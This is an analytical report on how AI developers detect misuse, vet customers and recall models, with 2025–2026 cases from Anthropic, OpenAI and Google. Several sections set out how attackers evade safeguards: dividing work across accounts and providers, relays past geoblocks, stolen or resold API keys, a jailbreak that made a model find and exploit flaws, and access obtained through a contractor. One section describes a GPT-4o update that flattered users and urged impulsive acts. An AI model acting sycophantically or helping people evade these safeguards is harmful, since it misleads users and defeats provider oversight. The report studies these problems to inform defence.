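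| | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 95 | About 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,500 |
| After the second check | About 86 | About 10,000 | 1 in 118 |

If the provider blocked everything that the first check flagged, it would refuse a million innocent requests a day to stop 95 harmful ones. The second check reduces the wrongful refusals to 10,000 but lets about nine more harmful requests through. If a reviewer could read 200 flagged exchanges a day, the provider would need 5,000 reviewers after the first check and 50 after the second.

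The second check helps this much only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If two classifiers both flag the same chemistry lesson as a weapons project, using both is little better than using one. Cunningham and colleagues found that the outputs of their probe and their separate classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, which helps explain why the combination worked well.

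A provider can improve the odds much further by counting flags per account. Suppose the billion requests come from 100 million ordinary accounts sending ten each, and five malicious accounts send the 100 harmful requests, 20 each. The first check flags about 19 of each malicious account's 20 requests. If the check's mistakes are random, an ordinary account has only about one chance in eight million of collecting three flags in a day. Selecting accounts with three or more flags would therefore find all five malicious accounts and about 12 innocent ones.

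In practice, false alarms are not random, because a virologist who triggers one will probably trigger another. The rule would therefore flag many more than 12 innocent accounts. It would also miss an attacker who sends each of the 100 requests from a different account. Still, the example shows why providers investigate accounts as well as scoring single requests.

Account histories can also reveal misuse that no single request would. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how the hacking group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether attacks on them worked. Any one of those prompts could have come from a security researcher, but their volume and repetition gave Google a much better reason to look closely.

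### What providers have caught

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or almost 8,000 a day, according to *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total covers more than dangerous misuse, because the company can also ban people for breaking its consumer terms or for using Claude from an unsupported country.

Case reports show more of what monitoring can find. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says this method has since spread to every type of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

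One case involved a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used AI at every stage, including to sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Another involved a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who targeted about 50 organisations around the world. Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it.

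Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in each case, used what it learned to improve its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Sharing intelligence can help people whom banning an account would not. In the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic also worked with victims, whose data criminals would still have had after the accounts were closed.

OpenAI's recent reports mostly concern propaganda and fraud. One of them, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that wrote social media posts on subjects such as data centres and electricity prices. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying but produced much of the other material. Most of the posts got little or no engagement, and OpenAI banned the accounts.

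In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts linked to a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian campaign that invented seven journalists. Antoniuk reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that some of the Russian campaign's false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

Google can combine what it sees in Gemini with what its investigators find on victims' computers. In September 2026, it reported disabling accounts and other resources behind several campaigns and using what it learned in its model safety systems, according to the trade publication SecurityBrief. In November, it described what its analysts believe was the first cyberattack run by AI from start to finish without human involvement. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the clues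 included comments in the attackers' code and victims' data on a server they had used. Investigators could find those clues without access to any AI company's logs.

### What published cases cannot show

These reports show that monitoring catches some serious misuse, but not what fraction it catches, because nobody counts the misuse that providers miss. A rise in bans could mean that misuse is growing, that detection is improving, or both.

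The cases are also a selected sample. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones and that they are not typical. Providers have more reason to publish successes, which make them look vigilant, than cases they missed until a victim complained.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and points out that Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to do harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well explain the finding, but there were also fewer opportunities to misuse Mythos because Anthropic released it only in April and only to invited users. Anthropic would also have found no malicious activity if its monitoring had missed it.

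Investigations that start with a lead from outside the provider offer some evidence about what providers miss. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. If providers recorded how often their own systems had already flagged such cases, they could roughly estimate their detection rate. The estimate would still leave out misuse that no one discovered.

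Trends in actual attacks are also hard to interpret. According to Otto, Google counted 22 zero-days (software flaws unknown to the vendor) that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with monthly averages of eight in 2025 and 11 earlier in 2026. Monitoring by AI companies has not stopped such attacks from increasing, but the increase might have been larger without it.

### Harmless-looking tasks and divided work

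Many harmful projects consist mostly of ordinary tasks. The Iranian operators asked ChatGPT to improve long articles and prepare pitches to editors, as a real journalist might. A classifier could interpret each request correctly and still not flag it, because the deception lay in who was asking and how they planned to use the answer.

Providers respond by looking for the purpose behind a series of requests. In the Chinese cases, users revealed their purpose by asking ChatGPT to edit internal work reports that described how they avoided detection on social media. One user called their accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. A more careful operator would not have given ChatGPT those reports.

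Models can also refuse the most sensitive part of a task. When one of the Chinese users asked ChatGPT to design a system to monitor online opinion, it gave general advice on storing and managing data but no ideas for collecting it. The user still got some help, since a surveillance system needs data storage too.

Attackers can also divide their work between accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that they use automated systems to register accounts and cycle through them. It also found malware whose operators could remotely replace its Gemini access keys if defenders blocked the old ones. Some attackers use stolen credentials, which hide their requests among those of a legitimate customer. Bans may therefore delay an operation without ending it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that returned to ChatGPT after an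 earlier disruption.

A provider can try to link the accounts through similar requests, shared infrastructure or payment details. It has much less evidence when the attacker splits the work between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that attackers may use different models at different stages. The returning Russian operators appeared to be using ChatGPT to write instructions for other companies' video models. The automated attack that Google reported in November 2026 combined frontier models with models running on local hardware, which no provider could monitor.

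Google's May 2026 report shows how little AI misuse one company may see. Its investigators found a zero-day attack that criminals planned to use on a large scale. The style of the code made them highly confident that an AI model had helped develop it, but they did not believe the model was Gemini. Google worked with the software's vendor and may have prevented the attack, though it had no record of the requests used to develop it.

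Companies can share warnings, as WhatsApp did with OpenAI. This works best for identifiable things such as an email address, a server or a distinctive piece of malware. It is harder when someone divides a task between companies so that each request looks ordinary. One company would have to share enough of these requests for another to recognise its part of the task, and doing so would expose innocent customers' conversations to more people.

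### Detection after the harm

Many of the operations in the providers' reports had done damage before the provider intervened. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen API key for roughly three weeks. A French-speaking hacktivist used stolen keys to run a month-long campaign and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The first article that OpenAI traced to the invented Iranian journalists appeared in July 2025, and the latest in October 2026. By then, about a dozen outlets had published or republished nearly 100 articles, according to Antoniuk.

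Faster review would help, but some attacks take only hours. In one ShinyHunters case, the attackers went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Reviewing suspicious accounts the next morning would have been too late for that victim. Only checks that act while the model is working could have stopped the AI's part in the attack, and that is when the least context is available for judging whether a task is harmful.

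Late detection can still protect later victims. Once Anthropic understands an operation, it can ban the accounts involved and look for the same pattern across all its other users, including in old logs. This depends on hosting the model, and it works better against attackers who reuse their methods than against a person who needs a model's help only once. For a biological weapon, where a single success could be catastrophic, catching the user afterwards is a poor substitute for refusing the request.

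### Privacy and contracts without storage

Monitoring exposes private information, as the misuse reports show. OpenAI quoted from its users' requests and described the internal reports they uploaded. Anthropic learned where two of the Chinese-speaking operators studied, and that one of them had interned at one security company and was applying for a job at another. These people were misusing the models, but the same access could reveal a journalist's source, a patient's illness or a company's plans.

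Automated review reduces how many conversations employees read, but it still produces false alarms. In the example above, reviewers would open about 10,000 innocent exchanges a day to find 86 harmful ones. Logs carry risks even if no employee reads them, because hackers can steal them and courts can demand them. A provider can reduce those risks by deleting logs sooner, but then investigators have less history to search when they discover a new kind of misuse.

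Some business customers negotiate contracts under which the provider stores neither their requests nor the model's answers. The industry calls this zero data retention. A bank or law firm may need such a contract to meet its duties of confidentiality.

Checks that run during the exchange can continue under these contracts. Anthropic's probe, for example, needs to store only one running score between tokens. If the contract allows it, the provider can also record that an account triggered a classifier, without keeping the text. It could then count flags per account, but its investigators would have no conversation to read to help them determine whether the customer was a criminal or a virologist.

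Deleting conversations weakens the later steps most. A provider cannot search deleted conversations for a pattern it discovers later, summarise hundreds of them to find a task split across them, or give them to the authorities as evidence. It can limit contracts that require deletion to customers it trusts, but this makes the initial decision about whom to trust more important.

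## Deciding who may use the model

Before answering any requests, a provider can check four things about a customer: whether they pay, who they are, where they are, and what they are entitled to do. Passing one check is weak evidence of passing the others. A penetration tester, who attacks clients' computer systems to find their weaknesses, might have a company credit card, a valid passport and an office in Boston but no permission to attack a particular bank.

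| Question | Usual evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Does the account pay? | A card or an invoice | Whether the user stole the card |
| Who holds it? | Identity documents, a selfie, a business registration | Who logs in later, and why |
| Where is the holder? | Network address, company ownership | Whether the user is hiding behind a relay or a front company |
| What may the holder do? | Professional credentials, a description of the work | Whether each task stays within that permission |

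### Payment and identity

Payment is weak evidence of who is using the model, because criminals can use stolen cards and one company invoice may cover thousands of employees. Requiring it does make opening many accounts more expensive. Anthropic and OpenAI treat payment as insufficient for access to their riskiest capabilities. Anthropic excludes free accounts from its cybersecurity programme and vets paid ones, and OpenAI warns customers that a purchase does not guarantee access to its equivalent programme.

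Anthropic checks identity through a company called Persona. Individuals provide a physical government document with a photo, and sometimes a live selfie, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic requires these checks only for certain uses. According to Techzine, its June 2026 change to the identity policy for consumers did not apply to Team, Enterprise or API customers. Yet the API is the most convenient route for anyone sending requests in bulk.

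In an interview with IT Brew (2025), the analyst Litan criticised OpenAI's checks on API customers because verifying an organisation does not verify the people in it. Litan argued that providers also need to profile users' behaviour.

Even a correctly identified person may lose control of an account. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes linking a real person to an account from protecting that account at later logins. OpenAI now requires individual members of its cybersecurity programme to log in with a physical security key, a small device that holds a secret nobody can copy, and gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to comply. This makes a stolen password much less useful, but the key's owner can still lend the key to someone else.

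Identity checks make bans more effective, since a banned user needs someone else's documents to return. They work less well against governments, which can issue genuine passports to their own agents.

### Location and ownership

Providers block some countries for legal or security reasons, most simply by checking users' network addresses. A user can get round this by sending requests through a relay in a permitted country. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, citing the *New York Times*, describes researchers who evaded Anthropic's geographic restrictions and hid the purpose of their work. Anthropic blocked them after its monitoring found suspicious activity, though it did not know whether they were trying to develop a pathogen.

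Network addresses are more useful when a provider already knows the customer. Organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised OpenAI model, must register the addresses they will send requests from. Someone who stole an organisation's key would therefore also need access to its network.

A company may also be based in a different country from its owner. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in unsupported regions such as China. This rule covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example. It is harder to apply where ownership records are secret, and a shareholder with 49% may still have considerable influence.

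For its cybersecurity programme, Anthropic also considers whether somebody could divert the model's capabilities or compel the customer to provide access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These factors concern what might happen after approval, such as an honest company receiving an order from its government.

### Vetted access for cybersecurity

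A vetted-access programme relaxes some of a model's safeguards only for customers who can show that they need it. This reduces the wrongful refusals that hinder security staff. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, and OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two.

| Tier | Intended work | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming software flaws | Individuals and organisations |
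| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and developing the tools for them | Organisations, up to 75 users each |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users each |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, checking software repairs | Individuals, organisations and governments |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research | Organisations |

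Anthropic asks for more evidence for each higher tier. Applicants for Defense Access verify their identity, describe their work and attest to basic security measures, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can submit a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A company's in-house team must prove that the company has a security programme, provide evidence of the team's skill, and confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers documents it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

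Approved users still face restrictions. Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data at every tier. OpenAI keeps standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for Daybreak Blue users, relaxes them for Daybreak Red, and requires separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. An administrator must also enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects, which limits how many employees get the extra capabilities.

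Vetting is much better at confirming a customer's profession than their permission to do a particular job. Anthropic relies on the testers to confirm that they have authority over a target, and a request to attack a client's server may look the same as a request to attack a stranger's. Monitoring therefore remains important after approval. Anthropic normally requires customers in the programme to let it retain their data to investigate misuse.

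Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can keep it when they use the relaxed safeguards. Anthropic is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which customers store the data themselves. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that customers will also carry out any human review by default. This protects their privacy, but an employer may not notice misuse by its own staff, or may be reluctant to report it.

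### Vetted access for biology

When ordinary users ask Fable 5.1 about life sciences research and development, one of Anthropic's Opus models answers instead. Anthropic conceded that similar restrictions on Fable 5, which covered virology, toxicology and molecular design, made that model unusable for professional biology research. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets approved researchers use Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards.

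Anthropic enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government and initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations. It has since released a successor, which vetted organisations can use through the verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

OpenAI runs a programme for biologists using its general models and another for GPT-Rosalind, its specialised family of biology models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The terms also call for a named person responsible for insider threats. A customer that suspects unauthorised access must notify OpenAI within 24 hours.

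OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two access tiers. Discovery covers everyday scientific work, such as interpreting protocols and planning experiments, while Research covers frontier work with more capable models. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly, so organisations that pass the harder review for Research get a stronger model and less monitoring. An academic lab at a US university can apply through its lead scientist, but approval covers only that lab.

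An affiliation shows that an institution employs someone and can hold them responsible. It is weaker evidence that a trained scientist won't deliberately misuse the model, and such a person has both a plausible reason to ask about pathogens and the laboratory skills to use the answer. To address this risk, OpenAI's terms rely on the institution to run background checks where appropriate and periodically review who has access.

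### Who sets the criteria

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, criticised these arrangements in its June 2026 paper *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The paper accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access, but asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse rejected applicants have. It also warns that restricting models to US organisations encourages other countries to rely on open-weight models or build their own.

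Anthropic now publishes much of the evidence it asks applicants for and lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, but it alone decides whether to narrow or withdraw access. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed identity check or explain the details behind it. Some secrecy is justified, because a complete list of checks would help impostors prepare. But an independent body could hear appeals without publishing that list, and with common standards a security firm would not have to prove the same facts to each developer.

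### Project Glasswing and the Mythos incident

Anthropic was much more selective about users when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In a draft blog post that leaked in March, it called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities within a few weeks, and withheld it from general release because attackers could use the same ability.

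On 7 April, Anthropic instead announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access for defensive security work. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) lists 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, and reports that about 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits. It hoped to give defenders time to fix their software before attackers had similar models.

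Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter and on documentation it had seen. According to The Next Web, the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

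The group met on Discord, an online chat service, to gather information about unreleased AI models. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with leaked information about Anthropic's practices to guess where the model was online. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's report that the group had used Mythos continuously, but not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Its members reportedly said they were curious, but they had an interest in presenting their use as harmless, so this account is weak evidence on its own.

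Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems. It said it had found no evidence that the access extended beyond those systems or affected its own. Jungco noted in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that the contractor's identity and the full extent of the access remained unclear.

The April incident in which data-labelling contractors obtained an API key is probably the same one. It also involved Mythos Preview, and the access lasted roughly two weeks, which matches the time between the announcement and Bloomberg's report. If so, the group used a key as well as a guessed address. Anthropic later said it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models, which is consistent with the group's account.

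The incident shows that restricted access is only as secure as the least secure partner that has it. Lindner, the chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. For example, if 3,000 people each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak would be about 95%.

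The reported route, however, was through an Anthropic contractor, not a Glasswing customer, so selecting customers more carefully would not have prevented it. Anthropic needed to control its suppliers' access as strictly as its customers'.

The delay also suggests that monitoring failed, and from its statement, Anthropic appears to have learned of the group from an outside source. Anthropic had given the model to only about 50 organisations, which should have made unfamiliar users easier to notice than among millions of accounts. But requests sent through a contractor's systems can look like the contractor's normal work.

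Nobody reported that the group had taken the weights. Lindner concluded from the incident that China must already have breached Mythos, but offered no direct evidence. Anthropic has kept the Glasswing members as customers and is moving them to its Specialized Access tier.

### Stolen keys and resold access

Someone who steals an API key can avoid most of the checks that its owner passed. The key works like a password that a program sends with every request, so the provider bills the owner for the thief's requests and may apply the owner's permissions to them.

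Microsoft took legal action against a group that used such keys to sell access to AI services. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (February 2025), the group collected credentials that customers had accidentally exposed online, altered the services' capabilities, and gave buyers instructions for making harmful content, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft obtained a court order to seize a website central to the operation and named four alleged developers in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The case shows that a provider can pursue sellers as well as ban accounts, though people in other countries may be beyond the court's practical reach.

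The ShinyHunters affiliates exploited the same weakness in 2026, using one stolen key for about three weeks. Shorter-lived keys limit this damage. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace their keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting long-lived keys for that tier on 15 December 2026. A seven-day limit would have ended the ShinyHunters affiliates' access within a week, unless they had also obtained the replacement key.

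Resellers also open accounts of their own and forward requests from customers in countries where the provider does not sell access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Some people use these services to copy a model's abilities through distillation, but others may just want a programming assistant. The provider sees the reseller's accounts and has to infer how many people use them.

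OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers from reselling their access or building it into products for outsiders. Anthropic can separately approve a security company's staff to use the relaxed models on a client's behalf, as long as the client receives only finished work and never sends requests to the model or sees its raw output. This lets smaller organisations benefit without giving each of them access, but Anthropic depends on the security company to check who its clients are.

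### How the law treats remote access

Export controls traditionally cover transfers of goods, software and technical information. Sending a weight file abroad easily fits that description, but answering a foreign customer's request is more like providing a service, because the weights stay where they are.

China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies. They would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore serve foreign users from China more freely than it could install the same restricted model in a foreign data centre. Technology already public through open-source releases is exempt. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must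 register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

The US position is less clear. In 2009, the Commerce Department advised that its export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power over a network, although they could cover sending controlled software to the user. In January 2025, it issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it abandoned the rule in May 2025. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology, mainly because foreign companies could rent advanced chips they were not allowed to buy.

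The department went further in June 2026, when it used an export-control order, since lifted, to stop foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's hosted models. It issued the order in a letter to one company, which does not set a general rule for other developers. A restriction based on nationality is harder to apply than one based on location. A provider can estimate from a network address that a user is in Boston, but it needs identity documents to find out whether that user is a US citizen.

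## Changing a model or switching it off after release

The US order of June 2026 took effect within hours because everyone who used the two Anthropic models relied on servers where Anthropic could shut off access. A developer that hosts a model keeps this power as long as it offers the model, and can also take milder steps than a shutdown.

| Measure | What the developer does | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
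| Adjusting a safeguard | Retrains a classifier, or edits the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation | Users whose requests now get a different response |
| Replacing the model | Sends requests to an older or newer version | Everyone who uses that model |
| Closing an account | Refuses requests from one customer | That customer |
| Recall | Stops offering the model | Everyone who uses that model |

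A new classifier suits a narrow fault, such as one trick that gets past the safeguards. Replacing the model makes more sense when its general behaviour is wrong, and closing an account is better when the problem is the customer. In spring 2026, for example, the US government asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and Anthropic quickly did so, according to a source quoted in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Officials reportedly suspected the company of ties to China. Some news reports named the company as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties.

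All four measures change what happens on a server, so they have no effect on a copy of the model that runs elsewhere. Such copies include published weights and can include a copy given to one customer under contract. Anthropic, for instance, has no off switch for its models on classified government networks.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reversed the change.

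OpenAI began releasing the update on a Thursday and finished on the Friday. By Sunday, it had concluded from the model's behaviour that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The episode lasted about five days.

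Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. It later concluded that its tests would never catch every problem. If so, a developer needs some way to correct a model after release, and OpenAI could do this for all its users because it ran the servers.

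### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and Claude Mythos 5 to invited users, on 9 June 2026. Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify flaws in software.

Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it on Thursday during a call with White House officials about something else, and the officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

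Accounts of the next morning differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no sign before its demand that it considered Fable a security threat. An Anthropic source said that officials phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

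The formal order came at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get government approval before letting any foreign national use either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m. The recall took less than five hours from the order and about nine from the phone call, including some time spent arguing.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Steptoe explains that under the "deemed export" rule, giving a foreign national in the US access to controlled technology counts as exporting it to that person's country. Blocking foreign network addresses would therefore not have been enough. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for Americans as well.

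Anthropic also needed the cloud companies that sold the models to cooperate. AWS said late on Friday that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

### The dispute over the reason

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the jailbreak had prompted the letter. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, someone had essentially asked Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix any flaws. The model found a few minor, already known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

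Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but its later claims were specific enough for others to check. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, head of the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

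Officials judged the danger by the model's overall ability. One told Axios that the administration did not consider rival models a national security threat because their abilities did not exceed those of Mythos. On that view, even a minor jailbreak of Fable 5 is worrying, because a better one might unlock abilities that weaker models lack. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access, and accused the company of a "lack of seriousness".

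The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists concern about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported motives. According to Herrera and Nolan, the *Washington Post* reported that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for Mythos. It also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had also been fighting Anthropic for months over military use of its models. According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the former White House official Dean Ball could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or "extreme national-security hawkery". The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic for convincing the government,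 through its own advertising, that its product was dangerous.

### Who kept access

Some Project Glasswing members could still use the earlier Mythos Preview, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Techzine. The order named only the two newer models. Everyone could also still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, its strongest generally available model before Fable 5.

Anthropic could withdraw one model or cut off one company without affecting the others, because every request identifies a model and an account. It had no similar record of users' nationality, and building one could mean collecting proof of citizenship from hundreds of millions of people. Ball predicted that users of Anthropic's models would have to prove their citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers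 and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on nationality.

### How the models came back

On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), which were US organisations. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic had withdrawn the models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day, starting with its own services. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable it on those platforms.

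Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so the model was slightly less convenient when users got it back.

The recall gave the government influence over Anthropic's later releases, because the other terms went well beyond the jailbreak. In a letter described by the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised designated government bodies early access to major new models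 and their safeguards, and a share of its computing power for government research.

### What recall cannot undo

Recalling a model stops it from giving new answers, but people keep the ones they already have. OpenAI could not undo the impulsive decisions that its sycophantic model had encouraged. According to InfoQ (2026), Mythos had found 23,019 software issues by the time of the June order, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. Defenders could keep repairing those flaws after the newest version was switched off, but an attacker with a similar list would also have kept it.

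Software that a model has written, whether a payroll program or an attack tool, keeps running after the model is withdrawn. But a program that sends requests to the model as it runs will stop working properly unless it can switch to another model. Withdrawing the model can therefore disable a hospital's assistant while a criminal's finished malware keeps working. The developer also cannot withdraw a model that someone else has already trained on the original model's answers.

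Recall also does not remove an ability that other models share. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that remained freely available, could also find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, so withdrawing Fable 5 made little difference to anyone looking for them. It would have made more difference if the jailbreak had exposed an ability that only Fable 5 had.

### Recall as a safety measure

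Anthropic says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible and that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. This is a good reason to want the power of recall. If someone found such a jailbreak for a model with dangerous abilities, the developer could take the model offline while working on a fix. David Sacks, a White House adviser, described the June recall similarly, saying he hoped that Anthropic would fix the problem, the government would lift the controls and Fable would return to general release.

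Another advantage of recall is that it can be reversed. If a developer or government withdraws a model by mistake, users lose it for a while, whereas leaving it running by mistake could let someone cause permanent damage. A mistaken recall can still do serious harm. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that the June restrictions hampered efforts to find and repair software flaws, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

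The June case is weak evidence that recall prevents harm. Nobody has publicly shown that the Amazon jailbreak led to an attack, and the eventual remedy was a classifier, which Anthropic could have added without switching the model off. The case does show that a developer can withdraw a frontier model worldwide in an evening, which would be valuable in a real emergency.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks, which would help decide when an emergency is real. The scale considers how much more a jailbreak lets users do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack then requires, and how easily others could find the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first measure. A government that accepted the scale could ask for a new classifier in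 such a case and reserve recalling the model for more severe ones. But the companies drafting the scale also sell AI models or access to them, so governments may want their own experts to do the scoring.

### Recall as a point of failure and a lever

The ability to switch off a model is also a risk for customers, because a single decision can take away a service that many of them depend on. Anyone who can command the developer can force that decision. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreigners, and hundreds of millions of people lost access to a model even though Anthropic thought the order was wrong.

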